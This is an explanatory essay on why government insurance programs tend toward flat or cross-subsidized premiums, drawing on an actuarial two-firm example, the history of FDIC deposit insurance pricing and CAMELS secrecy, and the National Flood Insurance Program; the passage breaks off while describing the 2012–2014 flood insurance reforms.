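# Why government insurance programs drift toward flat or cross-subsidized pricing

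## Flat, cross-subsidized and risk-based premiums

Government insurance is a state's promise to pay for losses that would otherwise fall on households, firms or bank depositors. Governments insure bank deposits, crops, pensions and exporters' unpaid bills, and they cover damage from home flooding, nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks. *Fiscal Exposures* (2019), a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, counted 148 federal activities that transfer risk or losses to the government, including loan guarantees, disaster relief and employee benefits. Only five of the 148 were insurance programs in the narrow sense, and all five collected premiums, assessments or fees.

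Private insurers cope well with risks that are small and mostly unrelated to one another, such as car accidents. The Congressional Budget Office noted in *How CBO Analyzes Public-Private Risk Sharing in Insurance Markets* (2022) that the federal government plays a large role mainly where risks are very large or where many policyholders can have losses at the same time.

A government that sells insurance can charge each party according to its risk (a risk-based premium) or charge everyone the same rate (a flat premium). Critics have long complained that governments drift toward flat rates even when the risks differ widely. Any government that agreed to cover catastrophic losses from artificial intelligence would face the same choice.

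### Building a premium

Suppose two firms each face one possible loss of $100 million a year. Firm A has a 1% chance of suffering it and firm B has a 4% chance. The expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, summed over all possible losses, so it is $1 million a year for A and $4 million for B. An actuarially fair premium equals the expected loss, before the insurer adds costs and profit.

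The $1 million and $4 million are averages, and neither firm loses that amount in any actual year. If the two risks are independent, an insurer charging fair premiums collects $5 million and pays out nothing in about 95 years out of 100. In a bad year it owes $100 million, which is twenty years of premiums. A private insurer therefore has to charge more than the fair premium to cover administration, selling costs, profit, and the cost of either holding capital against a bad year or buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The chapter *Catastrophe Risk Insurance* in the Economic Report of the President (2007) points out that the owners of that capital expect a market return on it, and that corporate tax on its earnings raises its cost further.

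The extra cost of capital is modest for car insurance, because the share of American cars that crash barely changes from year to year. It is much larger for flood insurance, because one flood can damage thousands of insured buildings. When a public premium is lower than the private one, some of the gap may be the cost of capital, which the government has left with taxpayers instead of charging for it. The public premium may still cover the expected loss.

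Now suppose the insurer charges both firms the same flat premium. To break even before costs, it has to charge each firm $2.5 million. A then pays $1.5 million more than its expected loss, and B pays $1.5 million less. That $1.5 million is a cross-subsidy, the part of a low-risk party's premium that pays for the losses of high-risk parties. The transfer goes through the insurer and doesn't appear on either firm's bill.

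### Why a private insurer loses firm A

A buyer who dislikes risk will pay its expected loss plus something extra for certainty, as Einav and Finkelstein (2011) explain in *Selection in Insurance Markets*. If that extra is worth $0.8 million to A, then A will pay up to $1.8 million, and at $2.5 million it will go without insurance. Even if A valued certainty enough to pay $2.5 million, a rival insurer that could see how safe A is would win its business by offering a policy at $1.5 million.

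Either way, the first insurer keeps only B. It collects $2.5 million against an expected loss of $4 million, so it has to raise the price to $4 million, which ends the cross-subsidy. In this process, called adverse selection, low-risk parties leave a pool whose price is too high for them, which raises the average risk of those who remain. With many firms spread between 1% and 4%, the departures can come in waves, because each price rise drives out the safest firms still in the pool.

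From 1909 to 1929, Kansas offered deposit insurance to state-chartered banks and made joining voluntary because cautious bankers objected to paying for reckless ones. The premium was nearly flat. Wheelock and Wilson (1994) report in *Can Deposit Insurance Increase the Risk of Bank Failure* that a bank with $100,000 of insured deposits and $10,000 of capital paid $45 a year, while a bank with the same deposits and $15,000 of capital paid $42.50. Wheelock and Kumbhakar (1995) found in *Which Banks Choose Deposit Insurance* that risk-prone banks were the most likely to join at the start.

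Then farm prices collapsed. Between September 1920 and September 1926, 122 state-chartered Kansas banks failed, 94 of them members of the insurance system and 28 not. Members outnumbered non-members by less than two to one (681 to 357 in 1923), but more than three members failed for every non-member that did. The system imposed special assessments, many banks left, and the fund ran out of money. Depositors at 88 failed member banks got nothing from it.

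Federal deposit insurance began in 1934, and that June more than 58% of Kansas's state-chartered banks were still uninsured, compared with 14% of state-chartered banks elsewhere. *Kansas Banking in the 1930s* (Spong and Regehr, 2012) reports that the uninsured Kansas banks held capital averaging 18.9% of assets, while the insured ones averaged 13.2%. The uninsured banks were smaller, which might have explained the difference, but the gap remained within each of four size classes. It is less certain why they stayed out, though banks across the country that declined insurance cited its cost, their own liquidity, and the prospect of subsidizing weaker competitors.

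Studies of health, life, car and home insurance have given mixed results on whether riskier people buy more cover. In some markets, the cautious people who buy the most cover also have the fewest losses. How fast a flat price drives out low-risk buyers depends on how much buyers' risks differ and how much the low-risk ones want cover.

### What insurance does to firm B

Insured Kansas banks may also have failed more often because insurance made them riskier. Depositors who expect to get their money back have little reason to monitor their bank, so the bank can hold less capital. This is an example of moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. Wheelock and Kumbhakar found both moral hazard and adverse selection in the Kansas system.

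Suppose firm B could cut its chance of loss from 4% to 2% by spending $1.2 million a year on safety. That would save $2 million a year in expected losses, so the spending is worthwhile. B would do it if it were uninsured, or if its premium fell from $4 million to $2 million as a result. Under the flat premium, B's effort would lower each firm's rate from $2.5 million to $1.5 million. B would save only $1 million, less than it spent, and A would save the other $1 million. In a pool of fifty firms, B would save $40,000.

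Insurance creates moral hazard at any price, and a flat premium removes only one of the tools against it. An insurer can still make B bear the first part of any loss (a deductible), or refuse to cover B until it has taken certain precautions. A government can also regulate B directly. But Einav and Finkelstein note that governments typically have no advantage over private insurers in reducing the costs of moral hazard.

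### How a state can keep the flat price

A government can do two things that a private insurer can't, and the simpler one is to make participation compulsory. Oklahoma, whose deposit insurance system was the model for the one in Kansas, required every state-chartered bank to belong. If the law makes A buy cover at $2.5 million, A can't leave the pool and the cross-subsidy continues.

Compulsion keeps low-risk members in a cross-subsidized pool only if they have no cheaper way to comply. In 1910, Texas required its state-chartered banks to carry deposit insurance but let them choose between a common guaranty fund and a privately issued policy. *Adverse selection and competing deposit insurance systems in pre-depression Texas* examined the banks' balance sheets at the time of that choice and found that the more conservative banks tended to take the private policy.

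The other method is to let the treasury cover the gap. Suppose the program charges both firms $1 million. A pays its fair premium, so it has no reason to leave and does not subsidize B. Taxpayers can expect to contribute $3 million a year for B. A private insurer run this way would end up in receivership. Government programs can often borrow from the treasury or levy surcharges after a disaster, and GAO's *Catalogue of Federal Insurance Activities* (2005) found that federal insurance need not involve premiums or money set aside for claims.

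In *The Government, the Market, and the Problem of Catastrophic Loss*, Priest (1996) sharply criticized compulsion. He argued that forcing low-risk parties to stay in a pool redistributes losses without reducing them, and may increase them because the low-risk parties then also have less reason to be careful. He is right about losses, but his argument leaves out what cover is worth to the people who have it. In the two-firm example, bringing A back into the pool creates $0.8 million of value a year, which is what certainty is worth to A. But A gets none of that value, because it pays $2.5 million for cover worth $1.8 million to it, while B's premium drops from $4 million to $2.5 million.

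Charging the firms $1 million and $4 million would create the same $0.8 million and leave it with A. So compulsory insurance allows a flat premium but doesn't require one. *Flaws in the Ointment* (Davies, 2006) describes a proposal by the economists Howard Kunreuther and Mark Pauly to make disaster insurance mandatory at risk-based prices, with separate government aid for residents who could not afford them.

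The case for one price is better when the insurer can tell the parties apart only roughly. Einav and Finkelstein give an example with three kinds of buyer:

- 10% of buyers have an expected loss of 20 and would pay up to 30 for cover.
- 60% have an expected loss of 5 and would pay up to 20.
- 30% have an expected loss of 4 and would pay up to 7.5.

A crude risk-based premium can leave more people uninsured than a flat one. In this example, a flat premium of 6.2 breaks even and everyone buys insurance. If the middle-risk group are all women, the rest are all men, and the insurer prices by sex, women pay 5, while the price for men rises to 8 and the lowest-risk men drop out.

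### Too low, the same for everyone, or collected late

Complaints about government insurance tend to conflate three pricing practices: charging everyone too little, charging everyone the same price, and charging only after a loss. The two firms help distinguish them.

| Pricing rule | A pays per year | B pays per year | Expected yearly gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair premiums | $1 million | $4 million | None |
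| One break-even rate | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | None |
| 63% off each fair premium | $0.37 million | $1.48 million | $3.15 million |
| One low rate | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Nothing in advance, losses split equally | $2.5 million on average | $2.5 million on average | None, if both pay |
| Nothing in advance, losses split one to four | $1 million on average | $4 million on average | None, if both pay |

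The 63% is the average share of crop insurance premiums that the federal government was paying when GAO reported in 2019. A discount like this underprices the insurance, but the premium still rises with risk, since B pays four times as much as A. The dangerous firm, B, still gets the larger subsidy in dollars, $2.52 million compared with $0.63 million for A. Aviation war-risk cover was also cheap for everyone after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress capped the premiums, and by the mid-2000s airlines were paying the government about $160 million a year for cover that, by one estimate, private insurers would have sold for $500 million. Those totals don't show whether safe and dangerous airlines paid the same.

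Collecting after a loss changes only when firms pay. On average, the two firms pay the same as under the flat premium if they split each loss equally, and the same as under the fair premiums if they split it one to four. But a firm that has just lost $100 million may no longer exist to pay its share, and a government may not want to impose surcharges on an industry that is still recovering. For this reason, the Economic Report of the President doubted that surcharges after a terrorist attack would ever recover the full federal outlay.

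Real programs often combine flat, cross-subsidized and risk-based premiums, so a large deficit is poor evidence of flat pricing. A program can charge everyone the same rate and still balance its books for decades.

### Drift as a claim to be tested

This arithmetic doesn't show whether governments actually drift toward flat premiums, which has to be tested. Priest's claim that they do is about as strong as any. He held that governments suppress differences in premiums, and in most cases eliminate them, because a state is committed to treating its citizens alike. But his main evidence was agricultural disaster aid, which charged no premium. Careless payouts under that program are weak evidence of how governments set premiums when they do charge them.

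The claim that government insurance programs drift toward flat or cross-subsidized pricing could be true as a tendency, but it is false as a universal rule. Federal deposit insurance charges banks according to risk, and by 2007 the federal flood program was charging newer buildings an estimate of their own expected claims. "Drift" also implies change, so a program that has always charged a flat rate has not drifted, and a program that moved from one rate to many counts against the claim.

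Six explanations are worth testing. Legislators may hold premiums down to protect constituents who would otherwise face the largest bills. Voters may think it unfair to charge people more for a danger they did not choose, an idea called solidarity. Those who gain from a flat rate may be better organized than those who lose. Regulators may fear that a high premium would expose a weak firm and cause its collapse. A government may price the cover to encourage a risky activity that its industrial policy favors. Or perhaps nobody knows the risks well enough to defend charging one policyholder four times what another pays.

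These causes can all operate at once, but they have different implications for what better data would do. If premiums are flat because programs lack data on risk, they should diverge once good data are available, whereas better data will change very little if organized beneficiaries are keeping premiums flat.

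## Bank deposit insurance and secret risk ratings

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at American banks and charges the banks premiums, which it calls assessments. The program is a good first test of whether missing data explains flat pricing, because examiners have graded the risk of American banks on a common scale since 1979. Premiums stayed flat for another fourteen years, so missing data was not the only obstacle to varying them by risk.

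### One rate for every bank

The 1933 law that created the FDIC required a uniform premium rate, and insured banks all paid the same rate for nearly sixty years, according to *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020), a study by the agency's staff. Bankers objected to the original plan's requirement that banks cover all insurance losses, with virtually no limit.

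The Banking Act of 1935 instead charged banks a fixed annual rate of one-twelfth of 1% of total deposits, or 8.3 cents per $100. The FDIC's chairman, Leo Crowley, wanted a rate below what past bank failures would have justified, because banks were still weak and had to rebuild their capital. He proposed protecting the fund in other ways, such as stricter entry standards for new banks and more power over existing ones.

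The single rate in the 1935 law put more of the burden on large banks, however sound they were. The insurance covered only the first $5,000 of a depositor's money, but the charge applied to all deposits. Suppose a city bank held $100 million in deposits, with $40 million insured, and a country bank held $1 million, with $900,000 insured. The city bank would have paid about 21 cents for each $100 of insured deposits and the country bank about 9 cents. This difference mattered less from the mid-1960s, because the FDIC handled most failures in a way that protected every depositor, so large banks got some benefit from the charge on their uninsured deposits.

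By 1950 the fund held more than $1.2 billion, and bankers were complaining that the rate was too high. Congress kept the 8.3-cent rate but gave back 60% of what remained after the FDIC covered its expenses and losses. In a good year, this cut the effective rate to a little over 3.3 cents for sound and unsound banks alike. According to the FDIC's *Options Paper August 2000* (2000), premiums and investment income roughly paid for the system from 1933 to 1989, even though the premiums ignored risk. Few banks failed in most of those years, however.

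Hundreds of banks and thrifts (savings and loan institutions) failed in the 1980s. The rebates ended, and taxpayers paid more than $130 billion to clean up after the separate fund that insured thrifts collapsed. Regulators, bankers and members of Congress argued about risk-based premiums throughout the decade, but the FDIC had no legal power to charge them. In December 1990 it asked for that power, citing the cross-subsidy and the need to give banks a reason to control their risks. In 1991 Congress went further and ordered the FDIC to base premiums on risk.

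The order of events is evidence against ignorance of risk as the main explanation for flat pricing. Grades for individual banks existed from 1979, but the law changed only after bank failures had drained the fund. However, those failures also provided much of the evidence that the grades had any predictive value.

### The nine prices of 1993

The first risk-based system sorted banks into three groups by capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the FDIC lose anything. It also sorted them into three groups based mainly on their CAMELS rating, the grade examiners give from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Together these groupings made nine classes, and every bank in a class paid the same rate.

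The FDIC later used data from 1985 to 2000 to calculate how often banks in each class failed within five years. For the years before 1993, it assigned banks to the classes they would have been in. The table shows each class's premium, in cents per $100 of domestic deposits, and its failure rate.

| Capital group | CAMELS 1 or 2 | CAMELS 3 | CAMELS 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 23 cents; 0.77% failed | 26 cents; 2.67% failed | 29 cents; 6.78% failed |
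| Adequately capitalized | 26 cents; 2.03% failed | 29 cents; 5.51% failed | 30 cents; 14.43% failed |
| Less than adequately capitalized | 29 cents; 2.30% failed | 30 cents; 7.10% failed | 31 cents; 28.84% failed |

Banks in the worst class failed about 37 times as often as banks in the best class but paid about 1.35 times as much for deposit insurance.

Suppose that a failure costs the fund $10 for every $100 of deposits. At these failure rates, the expected annual loss per $100 of deposits is about 1.5 cents for a bank in the best class and 66 cents for a bank in the worst. On that assumption, the best banks, which paid 23 cents, overpaid by more than 21 cents, and the worst, which paid 31 cents, underpaid by 35. A different cost per failure would change these figures, but no plausible cost would make both premiums fair.

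Much of the overpayment went toward rebuilding the fund after past failures. The fund was far below its legal target of 1.25% of insured deposits, and the 1991 law required premiums to average 23 cents until the fund reached it. Most banks were in the best class, so most of the money had to come from them. Garnett and colleagues also report that the range was narrow because charging the weak minority more might have bankrupted some of them. A private insurer can raise a risky customer's price and let it go elsewhere, but the FDIC was the only deposit insurer these banks had, and a premium that bankrupts a bank causes the loss it was meant to cover.

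The FDIC acknowledged that some cross-subsidy would remain, and it called the narrow range a preliminary step. It also asked whether to create a cheaper class for banks that posed minimal risk. Most of the 108 letters it received on the question were in favor, but the writers disagreed on what should qualify a bank. A discount for the safest banks would also have raised premiums for all other banks, so the FDIC dropped the idea.

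The table also shows that a bank's secret rating predicted failure better than its capital, which anyone could look up. Among banks rated 1 or 2, those with the least capital failed three times as often as those with the most, though the low-capital group was so small that its failure rate is a rough figure. Among well-capitalized banks, those rated 4 or 5 failed nearly nine times as often as those rated 1 or 2. Yet a well-rated bank with too little capital and a badly rated bank with plenty both paid 29 cents.

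### Free insurance for nine banks in ten

The fund for banks reached its target in 1995 and the fund for thrifts in 1996. Congress then barred the FDIC from charging any well-capitalized, highly rated institution while its fund stayed at or above 1.25%. Premiums then ranged from nothing for the best class to 27 cents for the worst.

This schedule widened the gap between the lowest and highest premiums from 8 cents to 27, making it more sensitive to risk by that measure than the one it replaced. But about 95% of institutions were in the best class, and for ten years almost every American bank paid the same premium, zero. The FDIC complained in 2000 that a bank with $100 billion in deposits and complicated risks could pay the same amount as the smallest and most cautious community bank.

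New banks and thrifts did especially well. By March 2000 there were 844 of them, with more than $44 billion in insured deposits, and most banks and thrifts founded since the funds refilled had never paid a premium. Banks that grew quickly also paid nothing for the added coverage. Between 1995 and 1999, one bank's insured deposits grew from $19 million to $1.2 billion, while another's shrank from $763 million to $423 million. The bank that shrank had paid considerably more in premiums over the decade.

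The arrangement also timed premiums badly. Insurance was free while banks prospered, but if the fund fell below target and looked likely to stay there for a year or more, average premiums would have to jump to at least 23 cents. The FDIC estimated that in hard times premiums could cut the industry's pre-tax income by almost $9 billion, which could reduce lending by more than $65 billion.

Congress most likely reasoned, as the FDIC itself suggested, that a full fund needed no more money. That makes sense if a premium is only a way of raising revenue, but it ignores moral hazard. None of the usual explanations for flat pricing quite fits this episode. Congress was not shielding the most dangerous banks, because they were the only ones still paying. Nearly the whole industry gained from the free coverage, so it is not surprising that it lasted a decade.

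### Wider prices after 2006

The FDIC campaigned against the zero premium, and in February 2006 Congress repealed it. The same law gave older banks a one-time credit of about $4.7 billion for their past payments. From 2007 the FDIC charged every bank, using four categories instead of nine. The table compares the 2007 premiums with the failure rates of the next few years, which included a severe banking crisis.

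| Risk category | Premium in 2007 (cents per $100 of domestic deposits) | Failed within five years (2007–2012 data) |
|---|---|---|
| I, quarter with the lowest premiums | From 5 | 0.51% |
| I, quarter with the highest premiums | Up to 7 | 4.57% |
| II | 10 | 4.82% |
| III | 28 | 13.09% |
| IV | 43 | 60.60% |

Premiums now rose nearly ninefold from the safest banks to the riskiest, a large change from 1993, but the failure rate rose almost 120-fold. (The comparison is rough because the FDIC raised all its rates in 2009.) The agency again kept the highest rates well below the historical cost of failures because a fair premium might cause a weak bank to fail.

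That reason can't explain the narrow range of premiums among healthy banks. Within Category I, which held most of the industry, failure rates varied ninefold, but premiums varied by only 2 cents. Historical data supported a spread of about 4 cents, and the FDIC had the legal power to charge it. The FDIC chose 2 cents because it had never charged healthy banks different rates and wanted to be careful. It moved to 4 cents in 2009, once banks were failing.

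The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then changed the base for premiums from domestic deposits to total assets minus tangible equity. Large banks borrow more from sources other than depositors, so their share of the base grew. Banks with over $10 billion in assets had held 80% of the industry's assets before the change, and their share of premiums rose from 70% to about 80%.

In 2011 the FDIC also began to score each large bank on how well it would withstand stress and how much its failure would cost the fund. In 2016 it gave small banks a new formula, based on a statistical model of which banks had failed. The earlier model had predicted downgrades by examiners, because too few banks failed in the years before 2006 to model failures.

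Garnett and colleagues compare how well the old and new small-bank methods would have ranked banks by risk, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Using data from 2006, just before the crisis, the old method scored 0.35 and the new one 0.70. Using data from 2009, during the crisis, they scored 0.90 and 0.94. The FDIC tested the new method on the same crisis it was fitted to, so the improvement is probably overstated. Still, the larger gain in 2006 makes sense, because almost any method can identify a bank that is already in trouble, so good data matter most for pricing banks that still look healthy.

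Under the 2016 schedule, basic rates ran from 3 to 30 cents per $100 of the new, broader base. Roughly half of the world's deposit insurers now charge risk-based premiums. A 2014 European Union directive requires every member country to take a bank's risk into account when setting that bank's contributions.

### The 2026 proposal to cut premiums

In 2023 the FDIC added 2 cents to every bank's rate, because a surge of deposits during the COVID-19 pandemic had pushed the fund below its legal minimum, by then 1.35% of insured deposits. The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), a trade group for small banks, had objected in a 2022 letter, *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates*, that the increase did not depend on a bank's risk or size.

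A uniform increase raises what banks pay without weakening their incentive to be careful, because the gap between the safest and riskiest banks' rates stays the same. For small banks, the range went from 3–30 cents to 5–32 cents. The schedule looks flatter because the highest rate fell from ten times the lowest to about six times, but a bank could still save up to 27 cents by becoming safer.

By March 2026 the fund had recovered to 1.43%. In June the FDIC's three-member board voted unanimously to propose lower rates, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC proposes to adjust assessment methodologies, rate schedules* (2026). The proposal would cut rates by 2 cents for small banks and 1 cent for large banks. It would also raise the cutoff between small and large from $10 billion in assets to $30 billion, which would reclassify 76 banks as small.

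Large banks could earn up to 1 cent more by preparing for failure. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026), a bank would get half a cent for showing that it could fill an online data room for potential buyers within 48 hours, and another half cent for giving the FDIC temporary access to its data and systems. In principle this is ordinary insurance practice, like a discount for installing sprinklers, because the bank lowers its premium by taking a precaution that should make a failure cheaper.

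The cut for small banks is less closely tied to risk. Each would get the same 2-cent reduction, which is 40% off for a bank paying 5 cents and about 6% off for a bank paying 32. Summers, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, estimates that yearly premiums at established community banks would fall from $1.6 billion to $1.1 billion.

The ICBA (2026) backed the small-bank cut on the day of the vote, arguing that community banks should not bear the cost of risks created by too-big-to-fail banks. But it objected to other parts of the plan in its comment letter, *Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026). It pointed out that 74 institutions would receive billions of dollars in reductions while 4,271 others shared about $1 billion. It added that the FDIC had not estimated how much the data-room tests would save, and that banks would get the data-access discount as soon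 as they signed up, although the first round of access would take about four years. The American Bankers Association, which represents banks of all sizes, asked for the full 2 cents for everyone, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers improvements for FDIC deposit insurance assessment, resolution plan proposals* (2026).

Small banks, which benefited from a flat rate on total deposits in 1935, now argue that large banks should pay more because they are riskier. The ICBA has a point about the discounts, since a risk-based discount requires an estimate of the risk reduction it rewards. But its members would gain from a wider gap between the rates for large and small banks, and in its letter the ICBA shows no similar interest in a wider gap between the rates for safe and risky small banks.

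The comment period closed on August 31, 2026, and by early December the FDIC had not issued a final rule.

### Why the premium is a secret

CAMELS stands for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners grade a bank from 1 to 5 on each, then use their judgment, rather than an average, to give it an overall grade. They see loan files and internal reports that outsiders don't. Research cited in a Federal Register (2026) notice on CAMELS indicates that the ratings contain information about a bank's condition that is missing from its public accounts.

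The ratings are confidential, so the FDIC also restricted disclosure of a bank's premium class. Anyone could see whether a bank was well capitalized. If a well-capitalized bank had revealed that it was paying 29 cents, a reader could have concluded from the top row of the 1993 table that examiners had probably rated it 4 or 5.

Regulators fear that depositors would act on that knowledge. Customers whose balances exceed the insured limit, now $250,000, can lose money if their bank fails, so they have good reason to withdraw their money early. A rush of withdrawals may force a bank to sell assets at a loss, and the bank can fail even if it would otherwise have recovered.

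Because the ratings are secret, there is little direct evidence of what publishing them would do. The closest evidence comes from emergency loans. The Federal Reserve lends to banks through its discount window, and banks have long worried that borrowing there makes them look weak. In 2007 the Fed began auctioning similar loans, which many banks could take at once without standing out. A 2015 paper by Olivier Armantier and three co-authors compared the two facilities and found that banks would pay about 0.44 percentage points more in interest to avoid the discount window, rising to about 1.26 points after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. The Fed did not publish borrowers' names at the time, so the extra interest measures how much banks feared that news of their borrowing might leak.

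In 1932, the public learned the names of some banks that had borrowed from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal rescue agency. Sriya Anbil, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found that the named banks lost more of their deposits than borrowers whose names stayed private. Most American depositors had no insurance then, so the same news would probably cause less damage today, but it could still cause some. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, where most deposits were uninsured, withdrew $42 billion in one day after the bank announced losses and a plan to sell shares.

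The fear of exposing weak firms is therefore reasonable, but it did not keep premiums flat. Secrecy let the FDIC charge a weak bank more without telling its depositors. The agency said it kept premiums within a narrow range because the fund needed revenue and because a large bill would harm a weak bank, which can happen even if the bill is secret.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, because outsiders can't check whether examiners grade a politically awkward bank too leniently, and a safe bank can't advertise its low premium to attract customers. American nuclear operators face a similar trade-off because their industry body grades their plants confidentially.

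### Risk charges that regulators do publish

Regulators already publish another kind of rating for large banks. Each year the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, names the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world's financial system and sorts them into groups. Banks in higher groups must fund more of their business with owners' money, starting at an extra 1% of risk-weighted assets. In the November 2024 list, JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in the 2.5% group, and depositors did not flee.

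This is weaker evidence against secrecy than it looks, because the surcharge reflects how much harm a bank's failure would cause, based on features such as its size and its links to other banks, rather than how likely the bank is to fail. Some depositors may even find the list reassuring because they assume no government would let a bank on it collapse.

Stress tests are a closer comparison, because they estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. Since 2020, the Federal Reserve has used the results to set an individual capital buffer for each large bank, and it publishes each bank's figures by name. The first such test was the riskiest, because regulators announced the results during a crisis. In May 2009, they said that 10 of the 19 largest bank holding companies needed about $75 billion more capital in total, and they named the 10. No run followed. The Treasury had promised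 to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. A published CAMELS rating of 4 would come with no such promise, and small banks would have more trouble raising money quickly.

### Proposed changes to the ratings

Two proposals in 2026 concern the ratings themselves. One, which the FDIC issued in June, would relax the rules on who may see them. Banks could share confidential supervisory information more freely with affiliates, lawyers, auditors and other service providers, without asking permission first (FDIC 2026). Under certain conditions, they could also share it during merger talks or with a senior executive to whom they had offered a job. The proposal would not let them share it with depositors or investors. Comments were also due on August 31, according to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report June 2026* (2026).

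The other proposal could change what banks pay. In May the council that coordinates federal and state bank examiners proposed tying the grades more closely to a bank's finances. Examiners now give "special consideration" to management when they decide the overall grade, and the agencies' analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggested that management had influenced that grade more than any other component. The proposal would end this special consideration. Weak risk management would generally justify a management grade of 3 or worse only if it created "material financial risk" to the bank, with exceptions for problems such as unreliable reporting or serious breaches of the law.

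Grades directly affect premiums. Under the 2016 schedule, a small bank with an overall grade of 2 pays a basic rate of at most 16 cents, while a bank graded 3 can pay up to 30. If fewer banks receive a 3, some will pay less without changing how they operate.

A fair argument for the proposal is that a bank should not pay more because its paperwork is untidy, and the ICBA (2026) supports the changes mainly because they would limit examiners' subjectivity. But the FDIC rebuilt its formulas in 2011 and 2016 to charge banks when they take risks instead of waiting for losses, and poor management is often visible before the losses are. How far the new rule would undo that work depends on how examiners interpret "material financial risk". Campbell (2026) reported in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that banks, credit unions and bank supervisors all criticized the phrase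 as legally ambiguous. If it includes risks that have not yet hurt a bank's accounts, premiums can still rise before losses occur. If it doesn't, a reckless bank could keep a good grade and a low premium until its losses arrive.

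## Flood insurance in the United States

Homeowners with flood insurance get a bill every year and can complain about it to a member of Congress, whereas bank customers never see the premium their bank pays for deposit insurance. The National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) is therefore a good place to check whether legislators hold premiums down to protect constituents. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the program, which has about 4.5 million policies and almost $1.3 trillion of coverage (Hemenway, 2026, *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*).

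### The bargain of 1968

Private insurers sold flood insurance in the 1920s, but the Mississippi flood of 1927 and more flooding the next year drove every reputable company out of the business. The federal government gradually took on more of the losses. Federal relief covered 6.2% of the damage from Hurricane Diane in 1955 and 48.3% from Tropical Storm Agnes in 1972 (Van Doren 2022, *The National Flood Insurance Program*).

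The economist James Buchanan later named this problem the Samaritan's dilemma. A government that can't refuse aid after a disaster gives people less reason to prepare for one. People who have watched it pay after every previous flood won't believe an announcement that no aid will come after the next one.

Suppose a house has expected flood losses of $4,000 a year, and its owner expects Congress to cover half of any loss. The fair premium is $4,000, but insurance would pay the owner, on average, only $2,000 a year more than federal aid would. Unless certainty is worth another $2,000 a year to the owner, the owner will decline, and the government can expect to pay $2,000 a year in aid. If a price of $2,400 persuades the owner to buy, the program loses $1,600 a year on the policy, which is $400 less than the aid would have cost.

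Discounted insurance can cost the government less than free relief. The National Flood Insurance Act of 1968 gave discounts to buildings older than the first flood map of their area. It charged newer buildings close to their expected losses, since their builders could check the map first. To join the program, a community had to restrict construction in its floodplain and require new buildings there to have their lowest floor above the level of a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year.

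The program's planners expected to need the discounts for about 25 years, while floods and storms destroyed the older buildings. Gilbert White, who chaired the 1966 task force on flood policy, warned that low premiums on flood-prone land would be a windfall for its owners and could make flood losses worse. Congress had already created a flood insurance program with a 40% premium subsidy in 1956 but never funded it, partly for fear of encouraging more building in floodplains, according to Horzempa's *Drowning in Debt* (2018).

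The discounts lasted longer than planned, but the share of insured properties receiving them fell from about 75% in 1978 to 28% in 2004 and 13% in 2018. For most of its history, therefore, the program drifted toward risk-based premiums without suddenly raising anyone's bill.

### How far premiums fell short

FEMA estimated in 2011 that owners with the remaining discounts were paying 40% to 45% of the full price. Under a practice known as grandfathering, other owners could keep an old, lower rate when a new map showed that their home was at higher risk of flooding. About 9% of policies were grandfathered in 2018, and other policyholders paid for the lower rates.

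Even the "full" price was a rough measure of risk, based on the type of flood zone and the building's height relative to the expected flood. Two similar houses at the same relative height paid the same rate per $100 of coverage even if one stood beside the river and the other at the far edge of the zone.

Past claims are a poor guide to the total shortfall, because claims from a single hurricane can exceed decades of premiums. In *The National Flood Insurance Program*, Dinan, Beider and Wylie (2019), economists at the Congressional Budget Office, used expected losses instead. They took county-level estimates from commercial catastrophe models, added their own estimates for hurricane rainfall and tropical storms, and compared the result with the premiums on all 5.1 million policies in force in August 2016. They estimated an expected shortfall of $1.4 billion a year, with a $1.5 billion shortfall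 in coastal counties partly offset by a $0.2 billion surplus in inland counties.

By this estimate, inland policyholders covered less than a seventh of the coastal shortfall, and the Treasury covered the rest. So the program's main fault was charging coastal policyholders too little, although cross-subsidies between neighbors could still be large. The Treasury first provided the money as loans. The program has borrowed nearly $40 billion since Hurricane Katrina in 2005, according to Senate testimony by Lehmann (2021), *The Case to Reform the NFIP*, and Congress canceled $16 billion of the debt in 2017.

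Private insurers could see which customers the program overcharged. In a modeling exercise that Van Doren cites, 77% of single-family homes in Florida, 69% in Louisiana and 92% in Texas would have cost less to insure privately than through the federal program. Between 5% and 21%, depending on the state, would have cost more than twice as much. At those prices, the federal program will lose its low-risk customers as private coverage becomes easier to buy, just as the insurer in the two-firm example lost firm A.

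### Biggert-Waters and its reversal

In 2012 Congress tried to end the discounts quickly with the Biggert-Waters Flood Insurance Reform Act, named after Judy Biggert, an Illinois Republican, and Maxine Waters, a California Democrat. An early version passed the House by 406 to 22 in July 2011. That vote is a better guide to members' views on flood insurance than the final votes in 2012, because the final version was part of a large transportation bill.

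Less than two years later, the Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act removed or slowed the increases that affected ordinary homeowners.

| Policyholder | 2012 law | 2014 law |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a discounted second home, business property or repeatedly flooded building | 25% more each year until the full price | No change |
| Buyer of a discounted home | Full price immediately | Takes over the discount, with gradual increases |
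| Owner whose existing rate is too low under a new map | 20% more each year until the full price | Keeps the old rate category |
| Owner whose home is newly mapped into the floodplain | The same phase-in | Low rate for one year, then gradual increases |

When Congress passed the 2012 law, few owners knew what it would cost them. Hurricane Sandy hit New York and New Jersey in October 2012, and FEMA then released new maps showing higher risks along the coast. Increases for second homes began in January 2013. In October 2013, FEMA began charging the full price to people who had recently bought discounted homes, and sellers feared that no one would buy their houses.

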